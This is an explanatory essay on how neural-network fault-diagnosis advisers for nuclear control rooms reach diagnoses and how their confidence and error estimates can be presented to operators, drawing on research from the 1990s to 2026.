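# Operator trust in neural network diagnoses in control rooms, and how to present those diagnoses

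## Diagnosis in a control room, and the neural network as adviser

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Given enough recordings of plant disturbances, each labelled with its cause, it can use the plant's instrument readings to identify the fault behind a new disturbance. Engineers have been trying this on nuclear plants since the early 1990s. In most designs the network is an adviser that reports a diagnosis to the control room operators but does not control the plant. The operators must then decide, sometimes within minutes, whether to believe the diagnosis, and they can err by accepting a wrong one or rejecting a correct one.

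### From alarm to procedure

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, pumps drive high-pressure water through the reactor core and on to steam generators, where its heat boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. An automatic protection system shuts the reactor down (a "trip") whenever the plant crosses certain limits. Many smaller disturbances, or transients, fall short of those limits, such as a stopped pump, a stuck valve or a leaking pipe. Thomas, Boring and colleagues (2013) explain in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* why plants leave these to operators. Automatic protection has to be conservative and usually stops the reactor, whereas an operator who finds the cause in time can often fix it and keep the plant running.

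In a typical US crew, two reactor operators work at the control boards. A supervisor with a senior licence stands back from the boards, reads the procedure aloud and gives the orders. A shift manager is in charge of the whole plant, and a shift technical advisor, usually an engineer, independently checks the crew's interpretation of events. Titles and numbers vary between countries.

The crew normally learns of trouble from an alarm. According to *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026), operators then assess the plant's condition and decide whether to enter an abnormal operating procedure, the written instructions for a particular fault short of an emergency. In a set of slides, Cho and Lee give the example of a pressure alarm in the component cooling water system, a closed loop that carries heat away from pumps and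 other equipment. Either a tripped pump or a leak in the main pipe could trigger this alarm.

The operator at the board calls out the alarm and looks for a second reading to confirm it, since a failed pressure sensor would produce the same alarm. If the pressure really has dropped, the operator checks whether a pump has tripped or the loop is leaking. A tripped pump draws no current, and starting the standby pump should restore the pressure. A leak drains the loop's surge tank, and a second pump would push more water out through the hole. The supervisor opens the procedure that seems to fit. Kim and Park's *Consideration on the use of Explainable AI in Operator Support System* describes the abnormal procedures in a Korean plant, which set out their purpose, the alarms and symptoms to expect, the automatic actions that should have happened, the urgent manual actions and the follow-up. The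 crew compares the listed symptoms with the boards, acts, checks whether the readings recover, and then restores the plant to its earlier condition. Repeating orders back and verifying each step independently catches errors, but Thomas and colleagues point out that it also adds to the mental load and slows the response.

Choosing a procedure is hard partly because there are so many. According to *Consistency check algorithm for validation and re-diagnosis to improve the accuracy* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the APR-1400, a large Korean reactor, has seven emergency procedures, and a crew can find the right one in a few minutes. But it also has 82 abnormal procedures, divided into 224 sub-procedures for different causes, and the plant's simulator tracks 2,829 variables. Symptoms also overlap. For example, loss of component cooling water is also a sub-procedure under reactor coolant pump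 faults, so a crew that began from the pump alarms could start with a different procedure from one that began with the cooling-water pressure. A crew that chooses wrongly, or too late, may let the disturbance grow until the reactor trips.

Because the procedures are built around symptoms, a crew can often act well without knowing exactly what has broken. Thomas and colleagues describe a coolant leak that shows up as humidity and rising water in the sump of the containment building. The prescribed actions work even if nobody can find the hole. But the crew still has to be following the right procedure and make some judgements that no procedure makes for it, such as estimating the size of a leak from the fall in a tank's level.

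The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how a wrong diagnosis can lead operators to make an accident worse. On 28 March 1979 the feedwater pumps of the second reactor stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the cooling water under pressure, had opened and then stuck open, and water drained steadily out of the reactor circuit. The panel light indicated only that the control system had commanded the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. The pressurizer's level gauge read high because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was forcing water up into the vessel. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the pressurizer, so they cut back the automatic emergency water supply that would have kept the core covered. Meanwhile, more than a hundred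 alarms had gone off. Over two hours passed before someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one, and about half the core melted. The crew had readings that pointed to a leak, but they had settled on another explanation, and their actions were consistent with it.

### How the network arrives at a diagnosis

The networks discussed here are classifiers, programs that assign each case to one entry on a fixed list. Bartlett and Uhrig (1992), in *Nuclear Power Plant Status Diagnostics Using an Artificial Neural Network*, trained an early one to tell normal operation from a handful of serious accidents, including a broken steam line and a leaking steam generator tube. Their examples came from a training simulator. Nearly all later work has also used simulators, because real plants produce far too few faults to train a network.

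Lee, Lee and Lee (2021) give a more recent and detailed example of the method in *A convolutional neural network model for abnormality diagnosis*. They used a full-scope simulator of the APR-1400, which operators train on and which reproduces almost all of the plant's systems. They started each run at full power and injected a malfunction, varying its severity from 0.5% to 95% and the time it took to develop from 10 to 30 seconds. They simulated ten faults and the normal state 300 times each, for a total of 3,300 runs. The simulator recorded 1,004 readings every second for 30 seconds, including temperatures, pressures, flows and valve positions.

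Lee and colleagues scaled each reading to between 0 and 1 and arranged the readings in a 32 by 32 grid, with zeros in the 20 spare cells. A second grid held the change in each reading over the previous five seconds. The network, a type developed for recognising images, passes small numerical filters over the grids, combines the results and produces eleven raw scores, one for each fault and one for "normal". During training, an algorithm compares these scores with the true answer and adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the right answer scores higher next time. It repeats this over many thousands of examples.

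Finally, the softmax function turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. With three faults and raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, the outputs are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the adviser gives the first fault as its diagnosis.

Such networks do very well on simulated cases held back from training. The network that Lee and colleagues built picked the right state for about 99.75% of its test samples. (Their headline accuracy of 99.95% is higher because it also counts, for each fault, all the samples of other faults that the network correctly ruled out.) Kim and colleagues trained two networks of different design on a harder task with 19 of the 82 abnormal procedures. One made 33 wrong diagnoses in 1,978 test cases, and the other made 16.

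Both results come from testing the network alone, with no operator present, and Kim and colleagues' test was easier than it may look. For most sub-procedures, they generated runs by moving in fine steps through the range of severities and timings, then set aside every fifth run for the test. Most test cases therefore had near neighbours in the training data. The error rates show how well a network diagnoses cases that fall between training examples of the same faults, but not what it would do with the other 63 procedures.

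### Why the highest score is not the chance of being right

Lee and colleagues follow common usage in calling the softmax outputs "predicted probabilities", but a designer who prints "84%" beside a diagnosis is making a claim that the arithmetic does not support. Doubling the three raw scores in the example to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the ranking and the diagnosis unchanged but raises the top output from 0.84 to 0.98. The gaps between raw scores depend on the network's design and how long it was trained, and nothing in the softmax step ties the result to how often the network is right. That link can only be established from a record of the network's diagnoses on cases it did not train on. The confidence is calibrated if, for example, diagnoses reported at 80% turn out right 80% of the time.

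The fixed list of faults is another difficulty because the network's outputs must add up to one across it. When something not on the list happens, the whole sum still goes to faults that have not occurred, and one of them may well receive most of it.

A network's probabilities also depend on the mix of cases in its training data. Lee and colleagues used the same number of runs for every fault, and no more for normal operation than for any fault. That is sensible for training, but a real plant runs normally almost all the time, and some faults are much more common than others. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of leaks and pump trips gives a probability of 0.9 for a leak and 0.1 for a pump trip, and these figures are exactly right for that even mix. If pump trips are twenty times as common as leaks in the plant, the odds of a leak fall from 9:1 to 9:20, which is a probability of about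 31%.

In practice, wrong diagnoses do sometimes receive high scores. Kim and colleagues had their networks choose a procedure and then a sub-procedure. They expected that after a wrong first choice, the second-stage score would be low or would fall over the following minute, and they used an automatic check to look for this pattern. The check missed 26 of the first network's 33 errors but only 3 of the second network's 16, although both networks had trained on the same data.

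### Why it advises and does not act

A nuclear plant's protection system already trips the reactor without operator approval. It can do so because engineers can verify each of its limits separately and because a trip takes the plant to a known, safe condition. The right response to a diagnosis, however, depends on the fault. The remedy for a tripped pump is wrong for a leak, so a system that acted on a wrong diagnosis would operate the valves incorrectly.

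The licensed operator is also responsible for what happens. Thomas and colleagues therefore require that any support system take no control action of its own, that its logic be open to the operator, and that the operator be free to disregard it or switch it off at any time. The line between advice and control is less clear than these requirements suggest, because in their design an operator who accepts the recommended procedure can have the computer carry out a whole sequence of steps with one command. They require the operator to verify independently that the procedure is the right one, and under time pressure much would depend on that check.

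Engineers cannot inspect a neural network the way they inspect a set of rules. An expert system, the older kind of diagnostic program, might contain a rule such as "if pressure and tank level are both falling, suspect a leak", which a reviewer can read and dispute. A network's knowledge is spread across thousands of weights, none of which means anything alone. According to the IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998), even expert systems had no fully developed method of validation when specialists met in Manchester in 1996, and plants then used neural networks mainly for more limited tasks such as conditioning signals and detecting errors. Kim and Park, who work at the research institute of Korea's nuclear operating company, still describe the deep network as a black box. They propose that it list the readings behind its diagnosis and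 leave the final decision to the operator.

Researchers disagree about whether a network trained on a simulator is ready for a real plant. Lee and colleagues argue that theirs is, because their simulator meets the American standard for training and examining operators. That inference looks weak. A simulator is good enough for people if the simulated plant behaves plausibly in the respects they attend to, but a network may rely on any regularity in a thousand channels, including some that exist only in the software. Real instruments are also noisy, and their readings drift. All the training runs began at full power, and a plant behaves differently during startup. Kim and colleagues call the mismatch between simulated and real data an unsolved problem. Cho and Lee also list faulty instruments and events outside the training data as obstacles, and expect trust in such systems to grow only gradually.

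### Use in plants in 2025 and 2026

American nuclear plants have quickly adopted artificial intelligence, mainly to search documents. The Diablo Canyon plant in California led this adoption with a records management system (Nuclear News, *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon*, 2024). In August 2026 the software company Atomic Canyon (2026) and three industry bodies opened a "virtual assistant" to plants across North America. It answers questions from industry documents and finds reports of similar past events; a troubleshooting function was still in development. Most of the 94 US reactors have signed up for the AI tools offered to them this year, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

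Other products come closer to diagnosis. Nuclearn (2026), a vendor, announced a tool that combines sensor data with maintenance history to diagnose equipment problems and sort alarms, and reports that several plants already use it. The announcement addresses engineers, who have more time to consider a question than the control room crew. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* describes PRO-AID, an Argonne National Laboratory tool that monitors a plant in real time and explains to staff what seems wrong, using automated reasoning and a language model. In 2025 the laboratory planned to offer it to new and older plants.

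None of these announcements describes a neural network that names the fault for a control-room crew during a transient. The announcements are mostly American, and a utility elsewhere could be running such a network without publicising it. Other kinds of advisory system have long been used outside the nuclear industry. Thomas and colleagues cite one at a power plant in Sicily and the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which advises the pilot to climb or descend. The airliner system works from the positions and flight paths of nearby aircraft, a much narrower problem than picking one fault out of two hundred, so its success is little evidence of whether crews should trust a trained classifier.

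The nuclear advisers described in the research literature are still prototypes. Thomas and colleagues installed one in a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory, but it did not diagnose faults itself, because the software was given the fault that the instructor had triggered. Cho and Lee have designed a screen for the control system of a commercial plant that shows candidate faults, the confidence in each and the time left before a trip, but they have not yet connected it to a simulator or tested it with operators.

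## Why early advisers were made to estimate their own error

The idea of giving operators a measure of doubt with a diagnosis is almost as old as nuclear diagnostic networks. Eric Bartlett's group at Iowa State University developed it between 1992 and 1996 while building advisers for two American plants. The group started from the network that Bartlett and Uhrig had trained to recognise a few serious accidents.

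A correct diagnosis in the first seconds gives a crew more time to act before a transient grows, but a crew that believes a wrong diagnosis can end up worse off than a crew with no adviser. Kim, Aljundi and Bartlett (1992), in *Nuclear Power Plant Fault-Diagnosis Using Artificial Neural Networks*, called it "unproductive" for an incorrect automatic diagnosis to mislead operators, and wanted the adviser to give a figure for the accuracy of each diagnosis. Networks did not provide one. They thought this had limited networks to jobs where checking mattered little or another method could do it.

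Reifman (1997) made the same case more bluntly in *Neural Networks and their Application to Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis*, a survey of 34 publications. He warned that a wrong inference during an emergency could mislead operators, with potentially catastrophic results. He thought the danger was greater with networks than with conventional simulation programs, because a network may answer with high confidence even about a type of transient it was never trained on. He knew of only one effort in the nuclear field to study how to validate such networks, the work at Iowa State.

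### The Iowa State advisers

The US Department of Energy funded the project for three years from April 1992. *Neural Network Recognition of Nuclear Power Plant Transients* (Bartlett, Danofsky and colleagues, 1993), the first annual report, set out the goal of building and testing a prototype at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The plant had a boiling water reactor, which sends steam from the core straight to the turbine. The prototype would go in the control room or in the technical support center, where engineers assist the crew in an emergency. After discussions with plant staff, the group chose 85 scenarios, from small steam leaks to a ruptured coolant loop, and 97 plant variables to record from the training simulator.

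A single network that has to separate normal operation from dozens of faults becomes large and slow to train. Basu and Bartlett (1993), in *Backpropagation Architecture Optimization and an Application in Nuclear Power Plant Diagnostics*, therefore split the task between two networks. A "root" network used all 97 variables to classify the plant's condition as normal (0) or abnormal (1). If the output was 1, a "classifier" network used the same variables to identify the transient.

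To choose the size of each network, the researchers started with one unit in the middle layer and added another whenever training stopped making progress. Once the network had learned the task, they removed the least important units until it began to fail. They wanted a network just large enough for the task, since one with too many units can memorise its examples without learning what they have in common.

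They trained this adviser on 37 simulator runs of 24 transients. The root network detected every transient in under 40 seconds, and the classifier identified every one within two minutes. For the largest coolant loop rupture, the root network reacted at once, but the classifier took 113 seconds. Basu and Bartlett (1994), in *Detecting Faults in a Nuclear Power Plant by Using Dynamic Node Architecture*, extended the design to 27 transients in 43 scenarios, with up to 3% noise in the readings.

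During such an interval, the crew would know that something was wrong while the classifier was still giving unreliable answers, and its outputs gave little indication of how unreliable those answers were. Its five outputs together formed a binary code with 32 possible combinations, unlike the networks with softmax outputs, which had one output per fault. The five outputs did not add up to one or rank the candidate faults.

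A small error in such a code can also change the diagnosis. In another design in the annual report, the code for a feedwater line break was 00110 if the break was inside the containment building and 00111 if it was outside, so an error in the last digit would send the crew to the wrong side of the containment wall.

Bad sensor readings could also cause errors. In a separate test in the annual report, the group trained a network on two accidents, then imitated a failed sensor by setting one of its 28 inputs to zero, first a coolant temperature and then a feedwater flow. For one accident, the network reached the right diagnosis only after 100 to 150 seconds. For the other, the fault made no difference. The group planned to put error-prediction networks at the top of the finished adviser to estimate the error in the diagnosis from the networks below.

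### Stacked generalization step by step

Training pushes a network's errors on its training data towards zero, so those errors are a poor guide to its errors in use. Keehoon Kim, a graduate student in the group, and his co-authors instead used stacked generalization, a technique David Wolpert published in 1992, to collect the network's errors on cases left out of training.

The data came from the training simulator of San Onofre, a pressurised water reactor plant in California. Each of the 113 training patterns paired an input x, the values of 33 plant variables at one moment, with the correct answer y, a four-digit code for the transient. The variables included reactor power, coolant temperatures, the pressure and level in the pressurizer, and the flows into and out of the steam generators.

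1. Take one pattern (x, y) out of the set and train the diagnostic network on the other 112.
2. Give that network the missing x. Its answer, g, will usually differ from y, and the error is g − y.
3. Among the 112 patterns, find the one whose readings lie closest to x. Record the vector k from x to this nearest neighbour, which holds one difference for each of the 33 variables.
4. Store x and k together as the input of a new pattern, with the error g − y as its correct answer.
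5. Put the missing pattern back, take out the next one, and continue until all 113 have had their turn.
6. Train a second network on the 113 new patterns, so that it learns to predict the first network's error from x and k.

In use, the first network, trained on the full training set, receives the current readings and gives a diagnosis. The second receives the same readings, plus the vector to the nearest of the 113 training patterns, and estimates the error in that diagnosis. In Wolpert's terms, they are the "level 0" and "level 1" generalizers.

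The vector k gives the second network the distance and direction of the present case from the nearest example the first network has learned. If the first network tends to fail when that example is distant, the second can learn that relationship. This adds computing time because the first network must be trained once for every pattern left out.

### What the error estimate measures

Kim and colleagues combined the errors in the four digits into a single number, the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose the correct code is 0100 and the network's outputs are 0.1, 0.7, 0 and 0.1. The errors are 0.1, −0.3, 0 and 0.1, and their root mean square is about 0.17. Rounding the outputs still gives the right code, but the second output is well short of 1. Kim and colleagues called a diagnosis "assured" once the estimated error fell below 0.1. If three digits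 are perfect, this allows the fourth to be off by just under 0.2.

They also suggested subtracting the estimated error from one to get the adviser's confidence, so that an error of 0.1 would mean 90%, but nothing in the method makes that number a calibrated confidence. The error estimate measures how far the outputs are likely to be from the right code. If one digit of a four-digit code is completely wrong and the other three are perfect, the root mean square error is 0.5. Even if the second network predicted that error exactly, the adviser would report 50% confidence in a wrong diagnosis. If that digit is instead halfway between 0 and 1, two codes fit equally well, but the error is only 0.25 and the reported confidence would be 75%.

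The group's term "error bounds" is also too strong. A bound is a limit that the error will not exceed, or will exceed only at a stated rate. The second network gives a single best guess of the error, which may be too low.

### Ten simulated transients

Kim and colleagues tested the two networks on ten simulated transients. The first network had 33 inputs, two middle layers of 22 and 10 units, and four outputs. The second had three middle layers and 66 inputs, because it received k as well as x. The table shows how long the first network took to settle on the right diagnosis and how much longer it took for the error estimate to fall below 0.1.

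| Transient | Correct diagnosis, seconds after onset | Further seconds until assured |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine trip with reactor trip | 30 | 1 |
| Loss of main feedwater pumps | 3 | 0 |
| Closure of both main steam isolation valves | 28 | 0 |
| Trip of all reactor coolant pumps | 2 | 0 |
| Trip of one reactor coolant pump | 62 | 0 |
| Turbine trip from 50% power | 1 | never |
| Loss of coolant with loss of off-site power | 14 | 0 |
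| Main steam line break | 4 | 31 |
| Stuck-open pressurizer safety valve, high-pressure injection blocked | immediate | 63 |
| Closure of one turbine governor valve | 16 | 0 |

The times in the middle column are available only in hindsight, because the experimenters counted a diagnosis as correct when the outputs came within 0.1 of the true code, which an operator would not know. In the main steam line break, an operator checking the adviser ten seconds after the break would have seen the right fault with an error estimate above the limit. The estimate fell below the limit 35 seconds after the break, 31 seconds after the diagnosis had become correct.

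The paper does not explain this delay. A likely reason is that readings change quickly early in a transient, and few training patterns fall between normal values and those of an established fault. The delay would probably do little harm, because a steam line break is severe enough to trigger automatic protection without the crew. They could use the time to check the steam pressure and whether pressure in the containment building was rising.

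In the turbine trip from 50% power, the network gave the correct diagnosis after one second, but the estimated error stayed above 0.1 throughout the roughly ten-minute run. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the other nine transients all started from full power. Bartlett and colleagues concede that the result looks like a failure of the method, but argue that it shows the method working, because the network had little basis for a confident diagnosis at half power. They expected more training runs at that power level to lower the estimate, but did not report trying this.

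There may have been an even stronger reason for doubt. In the training data, a plant at half power was either running normally or undergoing a turbine trip. The network could therefore have learned to call any disturbance at half power a turbine trip, without learning how turbine trips differ from other faults. This would explain why it needed only one second here but 30 seconds for the turbine trip from full power. A run with a different fault at half power would have settled the question, but the data contained none. If the network did learn this shortcut, its diagnosis was correct mainly because it had no other fault to choose from at half power, and the high error estimate was justified.

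### A correct diagnosis marked unsure

When an operator sees "turbine trip, unsure", the second network has predicted a sizeable error, based on the first network's mistakes in similar conditions. The diagnosis may still be correct, so the sensible response is to treat it as a possibility and look for evidence that does not come from the adviser. A turbine trip is easy to confirm, because the steam valves to the turbine close and the generator stops producing power. An unsure diagnosis of a fault with less obvious signs would need more checking.

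The weight a crew should give the candidate diagnosis depends on how often diagnoses marked unsure are right. If half are right, the adviser is still very useful in a plant with dozens of abnormal procedures, because the crew can check the suggested one first. The suggestion may only distract them if just one in ten is right. Ten runs are too few to estimate this rate, and the group did not try to.

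The two examples also call for different responses from the crew. In the steam line break the doubt cleared up within 31 seconds, so a crew with time to spare could wait, but in the turbine trip it never cleared up and waiting would not have helped. Ten seconds into either transient, the operator would have seen a diagnosis with an estimated error above the limit. The adviser had information that might have distinguished the two cases. A long vector k would suggest the plant was in a condition far from the training data, and the largest of its 33 components would show which readings were unusual. Kim and colleagues used the vector only as an input to the second network and did not propose showing it to anyone.

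The stuck-open safety valve was a simulated version of the accident at Three Mile Island. The network recognised it immediately and the diagnosis was assured after 63 seconds, far sooner than the real crew found the leak. The comparison favours the network because its 33 inputs included the flows of steam and liquid through the pressurizer's relief line, which the crew could not measure directly. With a gauge for that flow, they would probably have recognised the leak without an adviser.

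The table's most reassuring entries are hard to interpret. In six of the ten transients the further wait was zero, which means that the error estimate was already below 0.1 when the diagnosis became correct. It may have been below 0.1 earlier too, but the table starts counting only from the correct diagnosis. When one coolant pump tripped, for example, the network took 62 seconds to settle on the right answer. If the error estimate was low during that time, the adviser was presenting a wrong or unsettled diagnosis as assured, which the second network was meant to prevent. The discussion of the results does not address this problem. An evaluation meant to protect operators from wrong diagnoses would have to report how often the adviser called a wrong one assured.

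### Series association

The next step was to reduce the method's training time. Leaving out one pattern at a time is manageable with 113 patterns, but training time grows quickly with more transients, because there are more rounds of training and each takes longer. *Error prediction for a nuclear power plant fault-diagnostic advisor using neural networks* (1994) compared two ways of dividing the training set on the same ten San Onofre transients. In his doctoral dissertation, *Reliability assessment of nuclear power plant fault-diagnostic systems using artificial neural networks*, Kim (1994) developed two faster schemes and named them after the bootstrap, a statistical method that draws repeated random samples from one set of data.

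Kim's "error estimation by series association" also changed the second network's inputs, using the plant readings and the first network's output. Kim and Bartlett (1995) presented the method in *Error Estimation by Series Association for Neural Network Systems* as a general way to help users validate a network's answers, and tried it on a simple mathematical function and on plant faults.

The first network's output is a sensible extra input for the second network. The correct digit must be 0 or 1, so an output of 0.6 suggests an error. The second network can also learn that a particular diagnosis is often wrong under certain conditions. With stacked generalization, it had to predict the first network's error without knowing the first network's answer.

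Dropping the nearest-neighbour vector makes the second network smaller. The network would need 37 inputs instead of 66 for an adviser with San Onofre's 33 variables and four outputs, and 102 instead of 194 for one with Duane Arnold's 97 variables and five-digit code. The adviser also no longer has to search its training data for the closest match each time new readings arrive.

Kim and Bartlett (1996), in *Nuclear power plant fault diagnosis using neural networks with error estimation by series association*, applied the method to 33 simulated scenarios at Duane Arnold. These covered 25 distinct transients, from a main steam line break to the reactor failing to shut down when it should. They tested the adviser at several levels of severity and with noise added to the readings. They report that its error estimates were more accurate than those of earlier techniques and that it needed "considerably"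 less computation. This trial was broader than the one at San Onofre, where each fault had only one run.

The change may make the error estimates less reliable when the plant is in an unfamiliar state. The nearest-neighbour vector explicitly measured distance from the training data. Without it, the second network has to detect that a case is new from the readings alone, and it has no examples of truly new cases to learn from. Kim thought the error estimates could also show the designer that the network needed more training data. That use seems safer, because a designer has time to investigate a high estimate before anyone relies on the adviser.

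### How far the tests go

At San Onofre, Kim and colleagues tested the adviser on the same ten simulator runs that had supplied its training patterns. They began with 20 patterns, one from the start and one from the end of each run. After training the network, they ran it over the complete recordings, added the moments when its error peaked to the training set, and trained it again, so they were correcting its errors on the same runs they used to test it. They repeated this until, by their account, no peak exceeded 0.1, though some larger peaks must have remained early in the transients, since the adviser took up to 62 seconds to reach a correct diagnosis.

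Basu and Bartlett acknowledge this about their own adviser. They write that they knew the test data in advance and forced the training set to represent it. Most moments in the recordings were still new to the networks. If the San Onofre simulator saved its readings every second, as Duane Arnold's did, the 113 training patterns were about 2% of the total. But the rest came from the same faults, at the same severity and from the same starting conditions. The results show that a network can fill in the gaps within ten recordings. The networks were not tested on a steam line break of another size, or on one that began at 80% power.

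The second network's training data had a similar limitation. When Kim and colleagues left out a pattern, others from the same run usually remained in the set, so the recorded errors mostly came from a network that had seen the same fault a little earlier or later. A new kind of fault could lie much further from its nearest neighbour than anything in that record, and the second network would then be extrapolating just when the crew most needed a warning. Choosing patterns at the error peaks may have helped somewhat, because leaving out a moment that the first network once got wrong would tend to reproduce the error and give the second network an example to learn from.

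The size of the San Onofre error predictor is another reason for caution. Its layers of 66, 30, 20, 10 and 4 units have 2,820 connections between them, and Kim and colleagues had only 113 examples to set the weights. A network with so many adjustable weights can reproduce its examples without finding a rule that holds for other cases. The annual report warns of this danger in diagnostic networks, and acknowledges that many aspects of stacked generalization were poorly understood and that designers had to rely on intelligent guesses. A third network could estimate the error predictor's own errors, but it would raise the same doubts. In *Nuclear Power Plant Transient Diagnostics Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) instead had the classifier output "don't know" when a transient lay outside what it had learned.

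Kim and colleagues say that the limit of 0.1 was arbitrary. A higher limit would have assured the diagnosis of the steam line break sooner, and might also have assured that of the turbine trip from half power, but it would have let more wrong diagnoses through. To base the limit on evidence, a designer has to count how many wrong diagnoses each setting accepts and how many right ones it holds back. Ten transients, all eventually diagnosed correctly, provided too little data for this.

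These studies measured only the networks, and no operators took part. The group had originally planned to test the finished system in the third year, but the 1996 work still used simulated data and describes no trial in a control room. The group justified the error estimate by assuming that crews would check a diagnosis more carefully if warned that it was doubtful, and act sooner if told that it was assured. In 1997 Reifman cited the work as the only attempt at validation, but he still called for research to establish where a network's knowledge ends and to put error bounds on its conclusions.

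## Detecting diagnoses that should not be relied on

The error estimates developed at Iowa State using stacked generalization and series association combine every kind of doubt into one number. But a diagnosis can be wrong for different reasons, and the crew should respond differently to each.

A bare warning of "low confidence" leaves the crew to guess which of three problems they have, and each needs a different response. The plant may be in an unfamiliar state, because the fault is missing from the training data or began from unusual conditions such as half power. The crew should then set the diagnosis aside and work from the symptoms. If a sensor has failed, the adviser's list may well contain the right fault, but the crew should compare that sensor's reading with another instrument's. Two faults may also produce nearly the same readings, even when the sensors work and the network has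 trained on both. The crew then needs the names of both faults and an observation that would distinguish them.

### Answering "don't know"

An ordinary classifier cannot reject a case. Training moves the boundaries between faults until the examples of each fault lie on the right side. These boundaries extend past the examples, so every combination of readings is assigned to some fault. The gaps between raw scores also tend to grow with distance from a boundary, so a plant state unlike anything in training can get a top score close to one. The underlying premise is that designers know every class of fault beforehand, which *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) calls the closed-set assumption and treats as a bar to safety-related use.

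Bartal and colleagues argued in 1995 that a plant classifier needs to measure how close new readings are to its training data, which the usual layered network does not do. They used a probabilistic neural network, which keeps its training examples and compares each new case with them. It gives each example a score that is one at zero distance from the new case and falls along a bell curve as the distance grows, then averages the scores of each fault's examples. The diagnosis is the fault with the highest average, or "don't know" if that average is below a set limit.

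Suppose a new plant state lies four widths of the bell curve from the only example of a leak and five from the only example of a pump trip. The curve's value is about 0.0003 for the leak and 0.000004 for the pump trip. Dividing each value by their total, as a softmax does, would give the leak 99%. Before that division, both values are close to zero, which shows that the case resembles neither fault.

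Bartal and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulator data from San Onofre. They combined successive classifications of the same transient to steady the answer, and suggested that the nearest stored example could also help explain a diagnosis. The main difficulty is choosing the width of the curve and the limit. If the curve is too wide, the method treats unfamiliar states as familiar, and if it is too narrow, the method answers "don't know" for a leak slightly larger than any in the examples.

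In *Pattern Recognition Techniques for Transient Detection to Enhance Nuclear Reactors' Operational Safety*, Attieh, Gribok and colleagues describe a system that outputs "don't know" unless one of its networks produces a value very close to 1. Each network was trained to output 1 for a single type of accident and 0 for the other seven types and for normal operation. The training data came from simulations of the eight accidents at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, each at three severities and two power levels. From 350 recorded signals, the researchers kept the 65 that responded clearly and gave each network only the 8 to 21 that mattered for its accident.

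A network trained to reject seven particular accidents will not necessarily reject one that was absent from its training data. Attieh and colleagues had not yet tested the system on unseen or noisy data, so their results do not show how it handles unfamiliar faults. The networks could not distinguish a break in the hot leg, the pipe carrying water from the reactor to a steam generator, from one in the cold leg, which returns it. The signals were nearly the same, so the researchers merged the two into "loss of coolant accident". Merging them does little harm if the crew would respond to both faults in the same way, but it hides a distinction the crew needs if the faults call for different procedures.

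In both designs, the designer sets the limit by judgement. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) instead derives it from a record of past cases, using a method called SCOPE.

1. Train a network on four kinds of accident (loss of coolant, steam generator tube rupture, steam line break and feedwater line break) so that its internal representations of the same accident lie close together.
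2. For each short window of new readings, measure the distance to the fifth-nearest window in the training data.
3. Keep the largest distance reached so far in the transient.
4. Compare it with a cutoff taken from 142 simulated runs of the same four accidents, which played no part in training. For a 5% limit, the cutoff is the distance that about 5% of those runs exceed.

Once a transient passes the cutoff, the answer remains "unknown". With the limit at 5%, SCOPE wrongly rejected 3.8% of familiar accidents. At 10%, it wrongly rejected 6.2% of familiar accidents and correctly rejected 83% of unfamiliar ones. It caught four of the five well-represented types of unfamiliar accident almost every time, including the unplanned withdrawal of control rods.

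The fifth was moderator dilution, in which clean water slowly thins the boron that absorbs neutrons in the coolant. SCOPE caught an average of only 8.8% of these runs across five versions of the network, and the spread of the results is what one would expect if four versions had caught none. The readings change so little within each short window that they stay close to familiar data. This is a serious gap because slow transients are when a crew has time to use an adviser.

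SCOPE's statistical guarantee limits how often it rejects familiar accidents, but not how many unfamiliar ones get through. Calibrating a limit on the unfamiliar ones would require a representative sample of faults that nobody has foreseen. A stricter limit on rejecting familiar accidents also needs more data. A 1% limit takes at least 99 calibration runs, and after the author added a safety margin, even 142 were too few, so the cutoff became infinite and the adviser never returned "unknown". The guarantee also assumes that future transients resemble the calibration runs, and the author warns that sensor drift, an ageing plant or the operators' actions could break that assumption.

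### Running the diagnosed fault in a simulator

A simulator can calculate how the level and pressure in the pressurizer should change if a pipe is leaking at half a kilogram a second. D'Souza (2006), in *Intelligent Monitoring of Small Transients in a Complex non-linear system*, used such calculations to check diagnoses in a prototype adviser. The work had funding from the British naval nuclear propulsion programme.

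A classifier first looks for a major fault, such as a dropped control rod. If it finds none, three other networks, trained on small, medium and large leaks, estimate how fast coolant is escaping. A second simulator then runs a leak of that size, and the adviser compares the simulated pressurizer level and pressure with the plant's. If the values differ by less than 5%, the adviser shows the operator the diagnosis. Otherwise it withholds the diagnosis and reports an unknown transient.

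D'Souza's early tests produced the kind of error that such a comparison should expose. The first version had a single leak network, trained on leaks of up to 0.5 kg/s. It put every larger leak at 0.51 kg/s, because its output could go no higher. If the plant is losing 4 kg/s and the simulator is running a leak of 0.51 kg/s, their pressurizer levels will soon diverge, so the check can catch the error without examples of the network's past mistakes. D'Souza then added networks for medium and large leaks, after which about 90% of the estimates came within 10% of the true rate.

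Checking a diagnosis by simulation requires a simulator whose errors differ from the network's. D'Souza based the second simulator on the one that had supplied the training data, so the two agreed more closely than either would with a real plant. The program also compared only level and pressure. A leaking steam generator tube drains the reactor circuit and lowers both, so it could be mistaken for a pipe leak unless the program also compared, for example, radioactivity in the steam. The designer needs a model of each fault that can start from the plant's present condition and run faster than real time. The crew must also wait for the fault to develop. D'Souza's leak networks needed at least ten successive sets of readings before the comparison could start.

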